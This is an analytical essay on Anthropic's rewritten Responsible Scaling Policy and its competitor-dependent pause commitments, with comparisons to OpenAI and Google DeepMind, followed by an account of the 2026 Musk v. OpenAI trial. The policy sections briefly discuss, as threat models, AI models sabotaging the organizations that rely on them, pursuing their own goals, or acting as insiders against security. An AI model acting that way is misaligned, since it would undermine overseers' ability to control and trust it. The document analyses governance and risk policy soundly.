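In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier lab, to hold back more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. A pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, so it could have cost Anthropic far more than a few extra weeks of testing GPT-5 would have cost OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend largely on what its competitors do.

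### The promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a defined level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, it had to have a corresponding set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* quotes Anthropic's explanation that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than it could comply. Anthropic called the promise its "core commitment" in October 2024, in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. It was still in the opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

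Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which widened over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces the exception through the policy's footnotes. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then also have to press the US government to act. The promise had therefore depended on competitors for more than a year before Anthropic rewrote the policy, though this was disclosed only in the footnotes.

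To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025. That same month it narrowed the standard's security requirements to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers at this level mostly didn't involve a few employees stealing a model. That may well be correct, but when a company relaxes one of its own rules just before it has to comply, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had a sound reason or wanted to make compliance easier.

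### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.
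- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so the coordinated action that Anthropic had hoped for at higher capability levels wasn't coming.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research institute RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible".

The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, though it acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk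 of the model pursuing its own goals. The rewritten policy, version 3.0, dropped both the threshold and the requirement to make that case.

This timing is equally consistent with Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to fix the policy before reaching the higher levels and with the suspicion that it dropped the rule because the rule was about to apply. In Anthropic's favor, on the day of the announcement it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it interpreted the policy as not requiring one.

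### What Anthropic will do alone

The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from what the company thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarizes both from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2.

| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
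|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
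| Sabotage the work of organizations that rely on it | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, and systematic tests of Claude's behavior | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI itself |

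Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage but does not guarantee either. Its own plan is furthest from the standard in the last row of the table, where it consists mostly of research and monitoring. Level 4 security, which is meant to stop governments from stealing a model, is now only a recommendation.

Version 3.0 didn't remove any existing protection. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if competitors didn't match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Many of its more specific aims are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose public goals are explicitly nonbinding. Anthropic has met some of these goals early. In October 2026 it completed a system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards,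 nearly three months before the target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

If Anthropic defends going ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, the policy also requires it to publish the benefits of continuing, what it has done to encourage regulation, and what it knows about how its competitors' models and safeguards compare with its own. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to keep it to its mission. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors as an excuse, but the board and the trust can still approve the report.

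### Appendix A, scenario by scenario

Appendix A of the policy contains what is left of the promise to pause. It covers three situations, two of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Trigger | Commitment | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
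| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

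The two commitments don't cover the situation the labs have mostly been in, with several companies close together and at least one less careful than the rest. Anthropic then isn't far enough ahead for the first commitment to apply, and a single careless competitor releases it from the second. Appendix A follows the logic of the second payoff table, in which each company does best by doing what the other does.

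The commitment also requires Anthropic to delay while it leads, when a delay would do it the least harm. Anthropic would then use its lead to take precautions, as the leader does in the 2013 race model, but the commitment no longer applies once Anthropic loses that lead.

Even if every competitor were careful, Anthropic might not be able to tell. Suppose it has three competitors and is 90% sure of each one's safety measures. If those judgments are independent, it is only 73% sure of all three, and it would have to decide whether that counts as "strong evidence". Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to know which scenario applies. The secrecy about methods and the missing safety reports of recent years make this worse, because Anthropic has no duty to match a lab's precautions if the lab publishes little about them.

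After version 3.0 came out, readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause in other situations. In version 3.1, on April 2, the company clarified that it could pause whenever it saw fit. The current text adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. This corrects a possible misreading, but no competitor or regulator had been stopping Anthropic from pausing, and the company still hasn't promised to pause in those cases.

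### The threshold Anthropic has now reached

These commitments became much less hypothetical in November 2026. Anthropic can reach the threshold for automating AI research in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress is, or Anthropic expects it to be, twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace before such help. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, threefold from extra compute and threefold from better methods, doubling the pace would mean roughly an 81-fold improvement. The second route also requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the faster progress and that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

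Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents on November 10 that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day earlier the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was only about that model, while the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

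Outside researchers thought the threshold might have been crossed earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had crossed it by July 15, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it had been crossed by November, relying on METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's work, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative isn't public.

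If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model very soon, it has met one of the two conditions for the scenario in which it leads. The other is clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, which is hard to get when leads have often lasted only a few months. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. It may therefore have reached the most dangerous capability in its policy without the policy requiring any delay.

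### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a similar exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with a high or critical level of dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

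That last condition should prevent a race to the bottom, because a lab that always keeps stronger safeguards than the competitor it cites can't become the least careful lab. But its safeguards could still weaken a great deal. If a developer with almost no safeguards released a dangerous model, OpenAI could satisfy this condition with protections only slightly better than that developer's. The main remaining limit would be the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself. OpenAI could also argue that its release adds little danger because the other model is already available, and this would become truer with each careless release.

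Google DeepMind's exception is broader and vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if all the relevant companies used them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. The exception doesn't require a particular event, a public announcement or a minimum level of protection. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also treats the strongest safeguards as advice to the industry, but gives more detail on when Anthropic will follow that advice itself.

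None of the three companies is known to have invoked such a clause. OpenAI promised to announce any change, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't. Google DeepMind's wording would let it invoke its clause without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". By then, however, it had rewritten its whole policy because that situation looked likely, which a company can do instead of invoking an exception.

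### Whether pausing alone makes the world less safe

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful lab stopped while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and would have less influence on governments and competitors. Anthropic's chief executive adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a leading lab can get others to improve their safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in adopting those practices.

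There is evidence for this influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies built classifiers like Anthropic's. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with such frameworks. The frameworks also helped shape laws such as California's SB 53. But Anthropic had much of this influence while its policy still contained the promise to pause, so the promise evidently didn't prevent it.

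The argument depends on how much a careful lab would reduce the risk from its rivals by continuing, compared with pausing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful lab adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe over some period, and each of its two less careful rivals adds 4. If the careful lab pauses and nothing else changes, the total is 8 points. If it continues, its research and example might cut the risk from its rivals by 30%, to 5.6 points. The total would then be 7.6 points, making continuing slightly safer. But if the pause also led the rivals to slow down or take more care, cutting the risk from them by 10%, the total would be 7.2 points, and pausing would be safer.

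In this example, continuing is safer only if it reduces the rivals' risk by at least 25 percentage points more than a pause would. A pause could also raise the rivals' risk, if they gained customers and staff and used them to go faster. The race models described earlier predict different responses from rivals.

The strength of Anthropic's argument also depends on the length of the pause. A lab that stopped for a month would reduce risk while keeping nearly all of its customers, researchers and influence. A lab that waited for security that RAND considers impossible today could never catch up with its competitors. The argument is convincing for a pause that long but much weaker for a short one, and the old promise was to pause temporarily.

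Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, goes further in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic draws other labs into two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices. He considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks they don't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. He also points out that by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place. The two disagree largely about how safe careful development can be. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and if so, it matters a great deal who leads.

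### What the critics think Anthropic gave up

A promise to pause matters most when a company badly wants to break it, which is usually when a competitor is close. Critics argue that commitments that lapse under those conditions retain little of their original constraint. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME in February 2026 that without fixed thresholds that stop development, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment when anyone sounded the alarm.

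Williams and Freund also think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments and other labs to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would have neither effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting that came with them.

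Williams and Freund's overall verdict is nonetheless fairly favorable. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. In their view, it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because a company that relies on an exception has a strong incentive to understate how much risk it is adding. Anthropic still has that incentive under version 3.0 whenever it compares its own risks with its competitors'. Williams and Freund suggest promises that would not depend on competitors and would cost much less than a pause, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability.

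Mowshowitz's objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was more about trust. He asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises, and how far it had benefited from people who acted on them. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that nearly every Anthropic employee he had discussed the policy with called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the wording of the policy's opening sentence.

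### Anthropic's reply

He was commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in a personal capacity. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He acknowledged that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself. His defense describes the 2024 exception well, but the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, so the first people to rely on the promise had good reason to think it was firmer than he suggests.

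Williams and Freund had also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since done more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported on Anthropic's plan for policies that address the speed of AI research as well as the release of dangerous models, and in November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits. He still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

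His other answer is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission without a rule requiring it to. It did so again on November 30, when it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve security, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic evidently doesn't believe that every pause it takes alone makes the world less safe. But it chose the length of this pause, and under Appendix A it probably didn't have to pause at all.

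## Spring 2026: What the trial of Musk v. OpenAI showed

Elon Musk argued in court that OpenAI was not free to revise its founding promises, because he had relied on them when he donated about $38 million. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Former directors and executives testified about how OpenAI handled safety reviews and why its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

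### What Musk had to prove

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft in August 2024. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed most of the case to go to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Musk's fraud claims survived that ruling, but by the start of the trial only two claims remained against OpenAI and its leaders (Fortune, 2026). A third claim concerned Microsoft.

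- **Breach of charitable trust.** A donor creates a charitable trust by giving money for a specific charitable purpose. A gift for an organization's general purposes doesn't create one. Musk said he had attached two conditions to his donations: OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and it would make its technology open source.
- **Unjust enrichment.** Musk had to show that OpenAI and its leaders received a benefit at his expense and unfairly kept it.
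- **Aiding and abetting.** Microsoft would be liable if it actually knew that OpenAI was breaching a duty to its donors and gave it substantial help. A vague suspicion would not be enough.

The best evidence against Microsoft was an email from March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board. Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI training hardware. In the email, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that they had paid for an open research effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives in October 2020 include the phrase "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI.

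Scott's email is good evidence that the conflict between OpenAI's mission and its business was already visible in 2018, because he wrote it privately and Microsoft later became OpenAI's largest investor. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft knew of a legal duty. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft included a statement that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else, and before trial no witness had testified that they told Microsoft of a duty to Musk.

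Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and to dismantle the for-profit company. None of the money would have gone to Musk, but he owned a competitor that could have gained a great deal from OpenAI's difficulties.

### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions, that he had supported a for-profit company himself, and that he objected only because he didn't control it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said in an opening statement quoted by WYSU (2026), "We're here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way at OpenAI." Musk had started his own for-profit AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued.

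Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He also repeated OpenAI's argument that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money. The founders' 2017 emails support the claim that Musk sought control. But a donor who wants control can still attach conditions to a gift, so this part of the defense mainly gave reason to doubt Musk's motives.

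Musk didn't help his own case on that point. His lawyers tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the judge told the lawyers, before the jury came in, that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

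### The 2023 Microsoft deal and the 2025 recapitalization

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI gave up its commitments to safety and open source after its $10 billion deal with Microsoft in January 2023. It was the third and largest of Microsoft's main investments. The January court order gives the terms:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Limit on what it could receive | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
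| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Exclusive supplier of cloud computing, and exclusive right to sell one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputers, wider rights to sell OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | More supercomputers, still wider rights |

The limit fell from 20 times the investment in 2019 to six times in 2021 and 2023, as OpenAI had said it would for later investors. But a limit that grows by 20% a year doubles in about four years, so it would have constrained Microsoft less the longer Microsoft waited. The 2023 limit would have passed $120 billion in 2028.

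By the time of that deal, little of value was left in the nonprofit. After OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. A company representative testified that the arm's profit cap was above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would receive its share only of returns beyond the cap. Musk's lawyers called the cap illusory. That was somewhat overstated, given OpenAI's current valuation, but the nonprofit would have received nothing until OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

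Altman was also considering a change in who controlled OpenAI well before ChatGPT and the competition with Google over chatbots. In February 2022 he shared plans with Microsoft to restructure the company as it became "a more commercial effort". One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". This risk is a legal one, because American charities must not be run for the gain of insiders or investors. The plan dealt with it by reducing the charity's role, although OpenAI could in principle have reduced the private gains instead. The plan is some of the trial record's most direct evidence that commercial growth put the nonprofit's control in question.

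OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025, after negotiating the terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for almost a year. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of a new public benefit corporation, Microsoft holds 27%, and other investors and employees hold 47%. The Foundation kept special governance rights that give it formal control.

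David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk on how nonprofits should behave, thought the nonprofit had given up a great deal in both transactions without properly valuing what it got in return. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, pointed out in cross-examination that the Foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion. He asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more, according to Piedmont Exedra.

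Jackson's question doesn't rebut the criticism, because a charity can be very rich and still have sold an asset for too little. But Schizer didn't value OpenAI's intellectual property himself, so his testimony can't show how much the nonprofit lost, if anything. The size of the Foundation's stake may matter less for safety than its form. The Foundation's wealth is in company shares, so it benefits from OpenAI's commercial success much as Microsoft does, and it would bear part of the cost if it made the company delay a profitable model.

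### Two disputes over safety reviews

OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Some accounts describe it as a joint board with Microsoft. The trial revived two disputes about the board, which some press accounts conflate.

| | GPT-4 in India | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Before GPT-4's public release in March 2023 | 2023 |
| What happened | Microsoft tested the model without the safety board's approval | Altman said OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model needed no review |
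| Did a review come first? | No | Yes, by Mira Murati's account |
| Complaint about Altman | He didn't tell the directors about the test | What he said about the lawyers was false |

According to Windows Central's summary of a Wall Street Journal account of the events that led to Altman's dismissal, a director learned of the Indian test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. In a book excerpt summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that the committee had approved only one.

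The second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) and TokenFeed. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and sent the model to the safety board anyway. Former director Tasha McCauley gave a similar account and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

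*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article, merges the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 by placing the dispute before a "launch in India", though it later mentions the test as a separate complaint. Musk's lawyer, Molo, added to the confusion in court by asking Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, an assumption that contradicts Murati's account. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a reasonable standard for a nonprofit board, but Schizer was applying it to facts that Molo had supplied.

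The Indian test is the more serious failure of the review process, because a commercial partner used a model before the safety board had approved it. It is unclear why Microsoft didn't wait, and none of these accounts describes any harm from the test. The process worked for GPT-4 Turbo, but only because Murati checked. Her testimony is good evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but it doesn't establish that he knew this. He could have misunderstood his lawyers, although the earlier story about the three enhancements makes an innocent explanation somewhat harder to believe.

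A review by the board did not guarantee safety either. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to live coverage by Lopatto (2026). If she is right, the review that Microsoft skipped for its test in India would have been fairly crude.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Al-Sibai's *Trial by Fire* called the phrase opaque. The directors gave few details at the time but gave more at the trial.

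McCauley joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit that was "structured to resist pressure from investors". That structure worked only if the chief executive kept directors informed, but she testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said there was a crisis every few months and that senior leaders had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. Bloomberg reported that Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal. Sutskever sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, which he discussed in his deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

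The directors had also been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner said the board worried more about Altman's leadership and his dealings with investors than about the safety of ChatGPT. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* quotes her as saying the problems were "exacerbated by relationships with investors".

Her testimony shows that the disputes over safety reviews mattered to the directors mostly as reasons to distrust Altman, and that they didn't remove him to stop an unsafe product. Still, they couldn't judge whether OpenAI was releasing models too quickly if he told them that a committee had approved changes when it hadn't.

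### How he returned

The board appointed Murati interim chief executive and then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Brockman quit in protest. Microsoft offered to set up a new research division for him and Altman. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter in support of Altman, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

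OpenAI had written its 2019 rules to stop investors from using votes to override its mission. Microsoft didn't need a vote, because it supplied OpenAI's computers and could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. The directors could therefore dismiss Altman, but they risked being left in charge of a company with no staff. Murray and Andhov conclude that commercial interests prevailed over the mechanism that was supposed to hold OpenAI to its charter.

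The trial testimony complicates that conclusion, because several people who wanted Altman back gave other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety at OpenAI, signed the letter because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman but then signed a letter calling for his reinstatement to try to save the company from destruction, according to Fortune (2026). Murati had complained that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times reported.

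The three feared that OpenAI would collapse, which Microsoft's offer had made much more likely. None of them described wanting to protect investors or the value of their own shares, though few people would volunteer that motive under oath. The directors probably also hurt themselves by staying silent. McCauley testified that she heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", and the board had given staff little information to counter that claim.

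Campbell worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced. The episode also showed later boards the risk of dismissing Altman. A director who wanted to delay a model in 2024 would have known that most of the staff had threatened the previous board's survival within three days of his dismissal.

### The closing of two safety teams

Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. She testified that when she arrived, the company had two teams for long-term safety: one that became the Superalignment team, and her own AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare the world for very capable AI, including the danger that a few companies would end up with most of the power. She saw OpenAI turn from research toward products, and it eventually closed both teams. About half of her team left the company instead of taking other jobs there. She left too, because she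 saw no other position in which she could continue that work.

Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony says she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both teams. This is wrong, or at least misleading, about the Superalignment team. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had disbanded that team, after Jan Leike resigned that month. The two closures were therefore several months apart and can't have been a single decision announced at the end of the year.

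After closing these teams, OpenAI still tested its models for catastrophic risks before release. Customers don't pay for the kind of work that was lost, research on controlling AI that doesn't exist yet. If OpenAI had started to judge research by its use to products, one would expect it to close these teams. But Campbell didn't make the decision, and the reports of her testimony cite no internal document that explains it. OpenAI could also have believed that such research would do more good inside its product teams.

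In cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether developing AI required huge amounts of compute, like those Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That depends on how one reads the mission. Building AGI takes huge amounts of compute, as OpenAI's founders had concluded in 2017, but an organization that only studied AI risks or advised governments could manage with far less.

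Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called as a witness, also said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's. This was an opinion rather than an inside account of xAI, but it hurt Musk's side. It also limits what her other testimony can prove about OpenAI. If a newer competitor with a different founder and no similar nonprofit took even less care, the shift she described was probably due in part to pressures that affect the whole industry.

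### How far to trust the witnesses

Each side chose its witnesses to help it win, and many witnesses had their own reasons to favor one side. Murati now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats to the people they were testifying about. Shivon Zilis, another former director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. On the other side, Altman and Brockman were defending their jobs, and Brockman was also defending a stake of about $30 billion.

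They all testified under oath, and several admitted things that didn't suit the side they were helping. That makes Murati's wish for Altman to stay, Toner's remark that ChatGPT's safety wasn't the main concern and Campbell's view of xAI more believable. Murati also had firsthand knowledge of the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo. McCauley's version adds less than it seems to, because she was describing a conversation between two other people and may have heard about it from one of them.

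Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with the criticisms by Murati, Sutskever and Toner, and with OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had a financial interest, including the chip company Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. He replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," but the jury did not have to decide whether to believe him.

The trial produced much less evidence on whether OpenAI's models were dangerous. Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to get sidetracked: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, told the court that whichever company built AGI first would gain a large and growing advantage. That is the central assumption of the early race models, but Russell offered it as his expert opinion, not as something he had observed at OpenAI.

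The most useful evidence on commercial pressure is in documents from the time, such as Scott's email and the restructuring plans of 2022, because nobody wrote them for a jury. But these documents are old, and most of the testimony on safety concerned 2022 to 2024, when OpenAI had a different board and much less revenue. That testimony can support conclusions about how OpenAI behaved as it became a large business, but not about how carefully it reviews models in late 2026.

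### The verdict and the appeal

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the final decision was Gonzalez Rogers's. She immediately adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

The jurors answered only questions about time limits, according to the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026). They therefore made no finding on whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether anyone had enriched himself unfairly. They also did not decide which witnesses had told the truth about safety reviews or Altman's dismissal.

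The timing question was when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, what he was suing over. The limit for the trust claim was three years, so with a suit filed in August 2024, a discovery before August 2021 was too early. The limit for unjust enrichment was only two years. The main candidates were:

| Date | Event | Soon enough to sue in August 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk begins to suspect that he is "being swindled" | No |
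| August 2018 | Altman sends him the terms of the planned for-profit company | No |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the company | No |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | No |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | Yes |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it had moved out of the nonprofit, so he couldn't have known the full extent before 2023. This argument had some support, because Altman had written to him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", and there is no evidence that Altman told him the size of the profit cap. In January the judge had thought the question close enough to need a trial. But Musk's public comment in 2020 made it hard to argue that he had noticed nothing.

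Both sides claimed more from the verdict than the jury had found. Savitt said it confirmed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wrote that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" and that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

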